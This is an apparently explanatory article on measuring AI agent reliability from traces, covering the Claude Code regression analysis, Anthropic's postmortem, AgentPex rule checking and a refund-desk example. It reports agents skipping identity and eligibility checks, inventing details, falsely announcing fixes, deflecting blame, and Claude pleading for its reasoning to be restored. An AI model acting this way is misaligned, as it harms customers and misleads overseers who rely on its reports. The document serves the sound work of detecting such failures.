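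In one case, a component couldn't find a file it needed and switched to an unfiltered mode. It logged the switch, but nobody read the log message for five days. In another, the daily digest failed twice with the error "502: Bad Gateway". The original response gave the real cause, an exhausted usage quota, but each layer of software dropped part of the message.

Two other failures are particularly relevant to detectors. The system's checking software looked for each check's code in one field, but 67 checks had their code in another. For months, the software ran an empty program for each of these checks and recorded a pass. During the 60-day backup failure, the operating system also denied the diagnostic tools access to the disk. The tools returned nothing, and the diagnosis software recorded this as normal.

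A detector for skipped steps can fail in the same way. If it loses permission to read the refund logs, it may report zero faults, which the team may mistake for good performance. The report should give the number of opportunities the detector examined and distinguish an empty log from one the detector couldn't open. Wu found the 67 empty checks by deliberately breaking the system and noticing that a check still passed. Every week, the refund desk could similarly give its detector a run with the eligibility check deleted and confirm that the detector flags it.

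People found about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd. In one case, the system wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. A logging mistake had put error messages into the material for a nightly summary, and the model treated them as news.

The 70% is a rough figure from one system with an attentive owner. Unit tests found almost none of the failures, partly because a failure that a test caught immediately didn't qualify for the study. Failures that nobody had noticed by June 2026 are also missing. Claude, which helped to run the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper. The practical lesson still seems sound. Someone should regularly read complete replies as a customer would, even when every count looks good. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week for this.

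### The Claude Code logs

The best public example of measurement from incomplete records is an analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, filed a GitHub issue complaining that the agent had become unreliable for complex engineering since February. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reported that Claude had generated the accompanying analysis. Ben Vanik (2026) published that analysis in full in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April.

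The files didn't record whether the agent's work was good, so Vanik's analysis relied on simple behavioural proxies.

| Proxy | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | From 24 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 in the last week |
| Edits without a recent read of the file | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
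| Whole-file writes, share of all file changes | 4.9% | | 10.0% | 11.1% |

The second proxy roughly counts skipped steps, where the required step is reading a file before changing it. Vanik also had a "stop hook", a script that runs when the agent is about to stop. It searched the agent's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "not caused by my changes" and "should I continue?", and made the agent keep working if it found one. The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that date. The report concluded that Anthropic had caused the decline by reducing how much the model reasoned before acting.

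### Testing the proxies

The baseline is small. If 72 edits made up 6.2% of the total, the agent made only about 1,160 edits in the first two weeks, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. The same calculation puts the baseline at roughly 16,000 tool calls, or 7% of the whole dataset, and about 15 user interrupts. Chance is still unlikely to explain the rise to 33.7%. With 1,160 independent edits, the margin of error around 6.2% would be about 1.4 percentage points, and even a margin several times as wide would not reach 33.7%.

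A more serious problem is that the baseline may not have been typical. Vanik described January as the month when Claude Code worked as expected, but most of the January logs are gone. He sent 7,373 prompts that month, more than in February or March, but the surviving files contain only 97 requests to the model. According to him, Claude Code deletes logs after 20 days by default, so many other users couldn't make the comparison at all.

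The remaining data suggest that reads per edit could vary widely without any decline in quality. The ratio fell from 21.8 in the week of 26 January, for which only three days of data exist, to 6.3 in the following week. Both weeks belong to the "good" period, yet this fall is proportionally larger than the later one from 6.6 to 2.0.

The ratio also depends on the project. Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* lists 644 reads and 990 edits for a different project. That is 0.65 reads per edit, well below the level that Vanik's report calls degraded. An agent that reads a file once and then makes ten planned changes will have a low ratio for good reasons. The ratio will also be low if an agent inspects files with shell commands instead of the dedicated reading tool.

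Edits without a recent read are better evidence, because this measure connects each edit to a particular file. But Rhizome Lab's logs include "File not read yet" errors, which suggests that Claude Code can reject edits to files the agent has never opened. So some of the flagged edits were probably to files the agent had read earlier in a long session. How much this inflates the 33.7% depends on how far back the script searched.

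Sub-agents could add to the error. They accounted for 26% of Vanik's requests in March, and Claude Code can store their logs in separate files. If a sub-agent read the code and the main agent then edited it, a script that searched one log file at a time would report an edit without a read. Greater use of sub-agents in March could have raised the reported rate of such edits, even if the agents read code before editing it as often as before.

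The number of user interrupts depends on the user's behaviour as well as the agent's. Someone who has just seen several bad edits will watch more closely and press Escape sooner, so a modest decline in the agent's performance could produce a steep rise in interrupts. Still, a user is unlikely to start interrupting an agent 12 times as often for no reason.

The hook's count is the weakest of these proxies, although it looks the most dramatic. Vanik added every phrase in response to a specific incident, so the hook could hardly have fired before those incidents. A fair test would run the finished list of phrases over the stored replies from February. The same report counts six occasions before 8 March when the user had to correct the agent for avoiding responsibility, so the behaviour existed before the hook registered it.

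The hook also flags true statements as well as excuses, so an agent that correctly reports a "known issue" or a "pre-existing" test failure will trigger it. The headline total is 173, but the counts by category add up to 149 and the counts by day to 176. These differences are too small to change the trend, but apparently nobody reconciled them. Almost a quarter of the daily total came from a single day, 18 March.

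Workload grew sharply at the same time, which makes raw counts hard to interpret. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project. In early March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. The reported 80-fold increase in requests, from 1,498 to 119,341, is probably exaggerated. February has 5,608 user prompts, and each should produce at least one request, so the February request log must be incomplete too. The rise in edits per day, about 11-fold between the baseline and 8–23 March, is a more plausible guide to how much the workload grew.

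The missing detector explains why the hook never fired during the baseline much better than the smaller workload does. At the March rate of about one firing per 100 edits, a working hook would have fired about 11 times in that period.

Another reason for caution is that Claude wrote the report. Vanik asked it to analyse its own decline, and it ended by pleading with Anthropic to restore its ability to think. The analysis contains errors of the kind a contradiction count would catch. For example, Claude wrote that the model "always read the file first" in the good period, directly below a table showing 72 edits made without reading the file first. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the explanations need evidence from outside the report.

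### Was the reasoning shorter or only hidden?

On 5 March, Claude Code began omitting the model's reasoning from stored sessions, and by 12 March it was absent from all of them. Vanik's report estimated the length of the reasoning from the signature, a coded string that accompanies each block. In 7,146 blocks where the text was visible, signature length correlated closely with text length (0.971).

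Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the change affected only the display. He said the model still reasoned as before, but an analysis of local files might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. The report's own estimates support his claim that the reasoning itself had not changed. The median estimated reasoning length was about 560 characters on 1–5 March, before most of the reasoning was hidden, and about 600 after 12 March.

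But his reply doesn't explain the earlier decline. The estimated median had already fallen from 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, when all the reasoning was still visible. Cherny attributed the decline in this period to other changes. On 9 February, Claude Code had introduced a new model, Opus 4.6, with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. In early March, Anthropic also lowered the default effort setting, which influences how much the model reasons. Vanik replied in the same thread that the problem persisted with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking disabled.

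Cherny mentioned that hiding the reasoning removed the need to summarise it, so the text visible before March was apparently a summary. This also weakens the length estimates, because a shorter summary may mean less reasoning or only a different style of summarising.

Vanik's report also inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to demand. After the change, the longest hourly median signature length was 8.8 times the shortest, up from 2.6 times before. However, the longest median came from 1 a.m., which had just 13 blocks, and the next longest from 6 a.m., which had 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before the change. Estimated reasoning was also 18% shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what the rationing theory predicted.

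In a later comment, Cherny linked reasoning to assumed facts more directly. Another user had submitted five sessions in which the agent invented details, including a version number for a payment service and a list of software packages. Cherny reported that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns with inventions, whereas the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns, but the user replied that disabling adaptive thinking hadn't solved the problem. Five sessions are too few to settle whether too little reasoning caused the inventions, but they show why the missing field matters. Without it, customers couldn't do what Anthropic did and check whether the model had reasoned on a given turn.

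### Anthropic's postmortem

As Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported, Anthropic at first attributed the complaints to deliberate changes that it had already announced. On 23 April, it published a postmortem, a technical account of what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed three causes:

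- On 4 March, the default effort went from high to medium to reduce delays. Anthropic reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, began clearing it on every later turn. The agent continued to act but increasingly lost track of why. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final reply. It reduced coding quality, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

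Anthropic says the underlying model service was unaffected, so these faults were in the harness and its settings. Hiding the reasoning was not one of these faults.

Anthropic acknowledged that neither its evaluations nor its employees' use had reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were using a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. The new length limit had passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed the prompt's instructions line by line and used a broader set of evaluations.

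The bug also affected some users much more than others. Anthropic called sessions left idle for over an hour a "corner case", but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A rate over all sessions would have understated the effect on users like him, so the right denominator would have been turns after a long break.

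Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that affected 0.8% of requests to one model in early August 2025 and 16% in the worst hour at the end of the month. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and users, unlike the engineers, didn't know which servers and settings were in use.

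### Matching the dates

The timing makes it possible to test each explanation against the proxies. The table lists the known changes with the reads per edit for the same week.

| Date | Change | Reads per edit that week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | First day of Vanik's surviving data | 21.8 |
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking | 5.2 |
| Week of 16 February | No known change | 2.8 |
| 4 March | Lower default effort (confirmed cause) | 2.5 |
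| 5–12 March | Claude Code hides the reasoning | 2.5, then 2.2 |
| 26 March | Bug that clears old reasoning (confirmed cause) | 2.0 |
| 1 April | Last day of Vanik's data | 1.6 |
| 16 April | Length limit (confirmed cause) | No data |

By the last week of February, reads per edit had fallen to 3.2, about three quarters of the way from 6.6 to 2.0. This was before the earliest cause Anthropic confirmed and before any reasoning was hidden. The lower default effort may have contributed to the further decline in March, but perhaps not in Vanik's main sessions if he had already set effort to the maximum. The reasoning bug overlapped with only the last week of his data, and the length limit came two weeks after the data ended. The postmortem therefore confirms that Claude Code got worse for many users, but it doesn't explain most of the change in these logs.

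The new model and adaptive thinking fit the February dates best, but the match is only in timing. Vanik also said he had disabled adaptive thinking, which counts against that explanation unless he did so later. The work itself may also have changed. The expansion to ten projects came too late to explain the February fall, but the two original projects could have moved from exploring the code to writing it, which would lower reads per edit with any model. Missing February logs could have the same effect if the surviving sessions involved more editing than the lost ones.

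Outside measurements don't resolve the question either. Nolan cites the head of the security company TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another company, Veracode, found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks with Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Veracode compared the models only on security, so its result is weak evidence about faults in the Claude Code harness.

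The proxies show that something changed. Several moved in the same direction, by far more than chance would explain, weeks before Anthropic acknowledged a problem. This was enough to justify an investigation, but not to establish that the model was reasoning less, that Anthropic was rationing its reasoning, or even that the change came from the agent rather than the work it was given.

There would have been considerably fewer possible explanations if each trace had also recorded the model, the Claude Code version, the effort setting, the number of reasoning tokens, and an identifier linking sub-agents to their parent. In his report, Vanik asked Anthropic to provide the token count even when the reasoning text is hidden. He could also have given the agent the same old tasks before and after an update, using a saved copy of the code from January. If reads per edit had fallen on identical tasks,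 a change in the work could not have been the cause.

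## Which counts are informative

A team can calculate dozens of counts from a good set of traces, but most aren't worth watching. A count belongs on a dashboard if it meets five criteria.

| Test | How a team can check |
|---|---|
| It differs between good and bad runs | Compare its rate in runs with known good and bad outcomes, on tasks of similar difficulty |
| It moves when the agent changes and otherwise stays still | Run the unchanged agent twice on the same tasks, then run a deliberately weakened version |
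| People agree on the label | Have two people label the same sample separately |
| It is frequent enough to measure | Compare the expected number of events with the change the team wants to detect |
| Someone can act on it | Name the person responsible and what they would change if the count doubled |

### Difficulty and harness effects

Difficult tasks complicate the first test because they raise both the failure rate and almost every other count. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 software tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, so a team that flagged long runs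 would mostly be flagging difficult requests.

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rule-based counts on 2,500 runs of the same 500 tasks, using five combinations of model and harness, and then applied the same rules to a harder collection of tasks.

| Count | Successful runs | Failed runs | Direction on the harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop (at least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test) | 41.1% | 56.1% | Same |
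| Reading one file three times within ten actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% | Same, but weaker |
| Repeating a search within ten actions | 9.6% | 11.4% | Reversed |
| Claiming to be done without a successful test after the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% | Reversed |
| No test near the end of the run | 63.2% | 58.2% | Reversed |

The search loop was the most dependable of these, but it is still weak evidence of whether an individual run failed. The figures imply that 34% of runs with a search loop failed, compared with 27% of all runs. Part of that gap is probably due to task difficulty, since search loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% of runs on hard ones.

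A count can also fail the second test because it depends on the harness. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had similar success rates in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, but it made five or more edits without first using a planning tool in 49.6% of runs in Claude Code and 0.4% in OpenCode. Reads per edit, the measure from the Claude Code logs, has a similar weakness because it varies with the project.

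### How AgentPex scores a run

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a Microsoft Research tool that checks whether an agent followed its own instructions. A language model first reads the agent's prompt and tool descriptions and extracts the rules they state explicitly. The rules fall into four groups:

- output rules about replies, such as a ban on subjective comments;
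- transition rules about the order and combination of actions, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account;
- forbidden sequences of two tools;
- argument rules about the values that each tool accepts.

For an airline agent, AgentPex extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules. It also uses the customer's request to predict the necessary tool calls and the correct final state.

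Seven checks then score the trace from 0 to 100. A program handles the forbidden sequences, and an AI judge, GPT-5 mini, handles most of the rest, including whether each tool argument has a source in the conversation. AgentPex combines the results as follows:

overall score = the lower of (lowest critical score) and (weighted average of all scores).

The output rules and the predicted plan are always critical, with a weight of 3. Transition and argument rules have a weight of 2. The final state normally has a weight of 1, but becomes critical if the judge finds the outcome wrong. Taking the lower figure prevents good results on minor checks from hiding a serious failure. Scoring a run costs about 1.9 cents and takes 139 seconds.

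In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and received full marks from the benchmark, tau2-bench. AgentPex gave the run a score of 85 because of four subjective or overly polite phrases, including a remark that the itinerary now made more sense. It also found that the agent had never confirmed that the cancellations went through, and had four times written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the prompt prohibited.

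### Violations in perfect runs

Sharma and colleagues scored 424 runs by three fairly old models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude runs that got full marks on the benchmark, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. AgentPex's output score separated failed runs from successful ones only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.68. Failed runs averaged 56.9 and successful runs 70.2, and flagging every score below 65 would have caught 48% of the failures.

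One explanation is that the benchmark overlooks real violations. Claude failed to verify its own changes 30 times and did arithmetic without the required calculator 11 times. Cao and colleagues found violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs on a related benchmark. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why such lapses matter. A caller volunteers a booking reference, so the agent skips the identity check and changes the booking. The caller was the real customer, but anyone who guessed a reference could have changed the booking the same way. A count of skipped identity checks is useful even if it is unrelated to the benchmark's score, because the check exists to prevent fraud in other runs.

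The other explanation is that AgentPex's count mixes trivial breaches with serious ones. Of the 723 violations in Claude's runs, 449 were messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call. This breaks a rule but rarely affects the customer. The paper's totals also imply that at least 80 of Claude's 82 failed runs (about 98%) contained a violation. Because 83% of successful runs did too, the presence of at least one violation is too common to be of much use.

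Both explanations are partly right, but the second probably accounts for most of the 83%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 48 runs had only trivial violations.

The 0.68 may also overstate how well breaches of the output rules separate the runs. The prompt told the judge to treat a breach as severe if it affected the final outcome, and as moderate at most if the outcome was correct. The output score therefore depends partly on the judge's own opinion of whether the run succeeded.

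There is little evidence on whether people agree with the labels. Reviewers checked 13 of the output judge's flags and found no false ones, but with a sample this small, up to about 21% of flags could be false. The reviewers also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, and the check didn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Sharma and colleagues didn't score any trace twice, so it is unknown how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. A team could measure this by rescoring 50 old traces.

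### Severity grading

Grading violations by severity can reverse a comparison between agents.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 140 | 144 | 140 |
| Text and a tool call in one message | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Account changes without the required identity check | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| AgentPex transition score | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |
| AgentPex overall score | 57.6 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

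If both kinds of violation count equally, o4-mini is by far the best. If one skipped identity check is as bad as five combined messages, o4-mini falls behind GPT-4.1, and if one skipped check is as bad as 65, o4-mini is the worst of the three. An airline would surely consider a skipped check worse than that, since a stranger with access to an account can do real damage. Yet o4-mini received the best transition score and, narrowly, the best overall score. The weights may be part of the reason, because breaking a style rule can cap the overall score, while breaking a transition rule only lowers the average.

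A violation's grade should depend on what it could have caused, because grading by what happened in that run makes a skipped identity check look minor whenever the caller is honest. AgentPex's transition rules come closer to grading by possible consequences than its output rules do. Under the transition rules, a violation is severe if the prohibited tool call succeeded, moderate if the agent attempted the call and then corrected the mistake, and minor if something stopped the call before it ran.

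Rabanser and colleagues assign weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to low, medium and high severity, and use the worst violation in each run:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those runs).

An agent with minor violations in 40% of its runs scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.90, the same as an agent with severe violations in 10% of its runs. Few refund managers would consider the two equally safe, so a team should report severe violations separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an average can hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends considering both frequency and consequences, since most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

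For a refund desk, three grades of severity would probably be enough. A violation is severe if money or personal data could reach the wrong person, moderate if a customer could receive wrong information, and minor if it only breaks a style rule. Severe violations may be too rare to give a stable weekly rate, but each one should trigger an alert and a review. Sharma and colleagues warn that if minor deviations also trigger alerts, people will soon stop reading them.

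### Twelve reliability metrics

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the outcome, the mix of actions, the order of actions and the resources used stay the same | Several runs of each task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changes in data formats and tools, and reworded requests | A normal run and an altered run of each task |
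| Predictability | Calibration (whether 80% confidence means 80% success), discrimination (whether confidence is higher on successes), and the Brier score, which combines the two | The agent's confidence and the true outcome |
| Safety | The share of runs without a violation, and the severity of violations | An AI judge that reads each trace |

The seven consistency and robustness metrics need repeated runs, so a team can't calculate them from ordinary production traffic. Most requests arrive only once, and a shop can't repeat a refund just to check the agent's consistency, so the team has to rerun requests in a test environment. The predictability metrics need only one run per task, but someone must know whether the run succeeded. Only the two safety metrics can come directly from production traces, as the three coarse behavioural counts do.

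Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric deliberately ignores ability. If an agent fails on the same fifth of requests every time, a team can send those requests to people. If it fails on a random fifth, the team can't tell which ones to send. Small samples inflate the score, though. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.20.

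The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times and also faced five rewordings of each request, changes to the tools' data formats, and tool faults injected with a probability of 20%.

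Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably and violations became rarer, but consistency hardly changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also handled tool faults well but did worse when the user phrased the same request differently.

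The finding depends somewhat on how the overall score is calculated. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but excludes safety, which improved. Most models were already near the maximum on tool faults and format changes, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark. The lack of progress on consistency is the most convincing part of the result, and it means a team can't assume that a more accurate model will treat identical refund requests alike.

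### Operational counts

Most teams already have operational counts such as tool errors, loops, retries and cost, because ordinary monitoring software collects them.

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) defines the tool error rate as the share of tool results that have an error status. Several studies suggest that this rate is a poor measure of the agent's work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar error rates in successful and failed runs on business software tasks. In the coding runs that Shu and colleagues studied, GPT-5.4 solved 78.4% of tasks in a harness where the median tool success rate was 91.9%. In another harness, GPT-5.4 solved only 64.2% of tasks, although the median tool success rate was 100%.

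Tools can also fail without reporting an error. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a production system whose customer profile service began to time out. The software substituted cached or default values, so the logs showed no failures while wrong approvals increased. Pandey gives no figures, but the account is consistent with Sethi and colleagues' finding that agents fabricated most often when the tool's status was "ok". The tool error rate is still useful to the people who maintain the tools.

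Loops are easy to detect but common in successful runs. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) found loops in 20.66% of the successful runs of agents that operate graphical interfaces when instructions were detailed, and in 27.48% when they were concise. A change in how users write their requests could therefore raise the count. Loop detection is more useful for stopping a run before it wastes money. A Cloud Native Computing Foundation post about running agents in production recommends automatically blocking identical consecutive tool calls.

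Retries are ambiguous because trying again after a timeout is sensible, but repeating a request after the system has denied permission usually isn't. *Early Diagnosis* measures retry outcomes separately from tool errors to distinguish unreliable tools from an agent that recovers badly. The share of retries that succeed is probably more informative than the number of retries.

User corrections are closer to what a team wants to know. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, distinguishes corrections, rejections of the agent's work, reports that something is still broken, and interruptions. Reports of broken work can expose false claims of success. In one example, the agent announced a fix and the user replied with a screenshot showing the feature still didn't work. *Wink* (2026) used a more direct signal, reviewing runs users had marked with a "Dislike" button to find the most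 common problems.

However, a correction doesn't always show what to fix. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed developers' objections in 20,574 sessions. The most common cause was failure to follow instructions (36.49%), but in 26.85% of cases the conversation didn't show the cause. Users also report only what they notice. A customer who receives a refund can't tell that the agent skipped the eligibility check and has no reason to complain.

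The CNCF post recommends using cost as an early warning, with an alert when a session costs several times the agent's recent average. This advice is based on experience rather than a controlled comparison. It is reasonable for catching runaway loops, but the results on run length suggest that moderately expensive runs may cost more because their tasks are harder.

### Ranking the counts

The table ranks eight counts by how well they measure an agent's work. An asterisk marks a rating with direct evidence from the studies above. The other ratings and the order are judgements.

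| Count | Separates good and bad runs | Moves only with the agent | People agree | Frequent enough | Someone can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Skipped steps before important actions | Mixed* | Good | Good | Usually | Good |
| 2. Contradictions of tool results | Unclear | Fair, if tools are reliable | Good for amounts and actions | Varies | Good |
| 3. User corrections | Probably good | Fair | Fair | Varies | Fair* |
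| 4. Assumed facts | Unclear | Fair | Fair | Varies* | Good |
| 5. Loops | Weak* | Poor* | Good | Good* | Fair |
| 6. Cost | Poor* | Poor | Exact | Good | Fair |
| 7. Tool error rate | Poor* | Poor | Exact | Good | Good, for tool owners |
| 8. Retries | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |

Skipped steps rank first mainly because a program can detect them and the remedy is often clear. The evidence that they predict failure is mixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), but this may be because stronger models both read more and write better code. In Shu and colleagues' study, successful runs were flagged slightly more often for skipping the final test, perhaps because the rule checked only the last five actions. A team should therefore count the steps that matter for its own work.

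*From Evidence to Action* reports both the premature action rate and how often agents succeed when they complete the investigation and then attempt the action. Preventing premature actions should help if that success rate is high, but a low rate means the agent has other problems that more investigation won't solve.

Contradictions rank second because many harm the customer directly, regardless of the system's final state. In Rabanser and colleagues' τ-bench runs, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

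Where assumed facts rank among the three counts depends most on the kind of work. AgentPex's check on the sources of tool arguments gave all three models average scores between 98.1 and 99.1, so it barely distinguished them. In deployments where customers often leave out necessary details, agents would guess more often, and this count could easily be the most informative.

A team can replace many of these judgements with its own evidence. It could have people grade 200 random runs as good or bad without seeing the counts. It could then compare each count between good and bad runs for requests of the same type. If only 20 of the runs are bad, the comparison will reveal only large differences, but that should be enough to remove the weakest counts from the dashboard.

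## Using the counts to improve an agent

Once a team has chosen its counts, it has to find and remove the causes of the failures, and many teams get stuck here. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, 17 of whom struggled to turn evaluation results into improvements. One said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to act on without knowing what caused it. The fault could be in the prompt, the model, the document search or some combination. Coarse counts are easier to act on because each flag leads to a specific event in a specific run, which someone can read.

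### What teams do in practice

The best evidence on current practice comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 deployed agents. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's work, 52% used an AI judge and 42% used rules. With so few answers, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead.

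Recording runs seems to be more common than evaluating them. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 94% of respondents with agents in production could observe them in some way, and 71.5% could trace individual steps. But only 52.4% of all respondents ran evaluations on test sets, and 37.3% evaluated live runs. Many teams apparently have the traces they need for coarse counts but haven't started counting. According to *AI Agent Development Status and Trend Summary* (2025), most of the survey's 1,340 responses came from users of LangChain's own software, so the figures for agent developers in general may be lower.

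### One failure from first reading to fix

The refund desk's skipped eligibility check can show how the whole process works. The numbers in this example are invented.

The agent makes 2,500 refund calls a week. Two reviewers read 100 randomly chosen refund runs, write down anything that went wrong, and group their notes. Six runs lack an eligibility check, three misstate the refund amount, and two contain a guessed product code. The missing check is the most common failure and probably the most expensive, so the team starts with it.

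AAIF recommends reviewing risky runs, such as those with high costs, repeated retries or effects outside the system, instead of a random sample. This should find more failures per hour of reading, but it can't show how often failures occur across all runs, and it will miss failures that show none of the warning signs. A team could use the random sample to decide what to count and add risky runs when it wants more examples. AAIF also suggests starting with five runs. That is enough to notice very common problems, but a failure that affects 6% of runs has only a 27% chance of appearing among five.

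The reviewers turn the failure into a yes-or-no question: did the agent request a refund without first checking eligibility? They separately label the same 200 new runs. Each marks 13 as faulty, but they agree on only ten, which gives a kappa of 0.75. All six disagreements concern orders with several items, where the agent checked one item and refunded another. The reviewers change the question to ask about each refunded item, label another 200 runs, and disagree on one. Kappa rises to 0.95, and after they settle the disagreement, the sample contains 12 faulty runs.

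An engineer then writes a script to apply the definition. It flags all 12 faulty runs and three clean ones, in which a supervisor had recorded approval of the refund in a field the script didn't read. After the engineer fixes this, the script's results match the reviewers' on 100 further runs. It finds 154 skipped checks in the next full week, a baseline of 6.2%.

The team reads some of the flagged runs and finds two main causes. The agent often checks only one item in an order, and when the eligibility tool times out, it often pays the refund anyway. The team first adds an instruction to check every item. For two weeks, it assigns requests at random to the old or new prompt, and the agent makes 2,500 refund calls with each. The team then runs a second test of the same size, adding a clearer error message for timeouts.

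| Cause of the skipped check | Original agent | With the instruction | With the instruction and clearer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked only one of several items | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| Eligibility tool timed out | 45 | 44 | 6 |
| No clear cause | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| Total, share of refund calls | 150 (6.0%) | 75 (3.0%) | 30 (1.2%) |

The instruction reduced the rate by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 4.1. The breakdown by cause makes the result more convincing, because each change mainly reduced the failures it was meant to fix. The total alone would not have shown that the instruction did nothing about timeouts.

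Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, works in a similar way. For its card-delivery agent, three operations analysts labelled each example and each wrote an explanation, and the majority decided the label. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes this process and reports that a few hundred good yes-or-no labels are enough to build a useful AI judge.

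However, one of Nubank's judges, using a short handwritten prompt, was at first right only 69% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 78% of the time. Software that rewrote the prompt automatically raised the judge's accuracy to 89%. But the test set contained only about 27 examples, so the final judge got just three more right than always giving the more common answer would have.

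### Choosing a remedy

Before choosing a fix, a team should check whether the agent could have succeeded. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta separates failures by the agent from cases where the business never supplied the necessary information. If an agent's eligibility tool has no return period for kettles, the shop has to enter one, because a new prompt won't help.

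If the agent is at fault, the remedies differ in how much they guarantee and in what they do to the metric.

| Remedy | Suitable when | Effect on the skipped-step count |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | The agent lacks a rule or misreads it | Usually falls, but rarely to zero |
| Clearer tool error | The agent carries on after a failed call | Falls in runs where the tool fails |
| Hard check in code | A skipped step could do serious harm | The count of blocked attempts replaces it |
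| Two tools combined into one | The steps always follow the same order | No longer applies, because the agent can't skip the step |
| Different model | Several unrelated failures persist | Can move either way, along with every other count |

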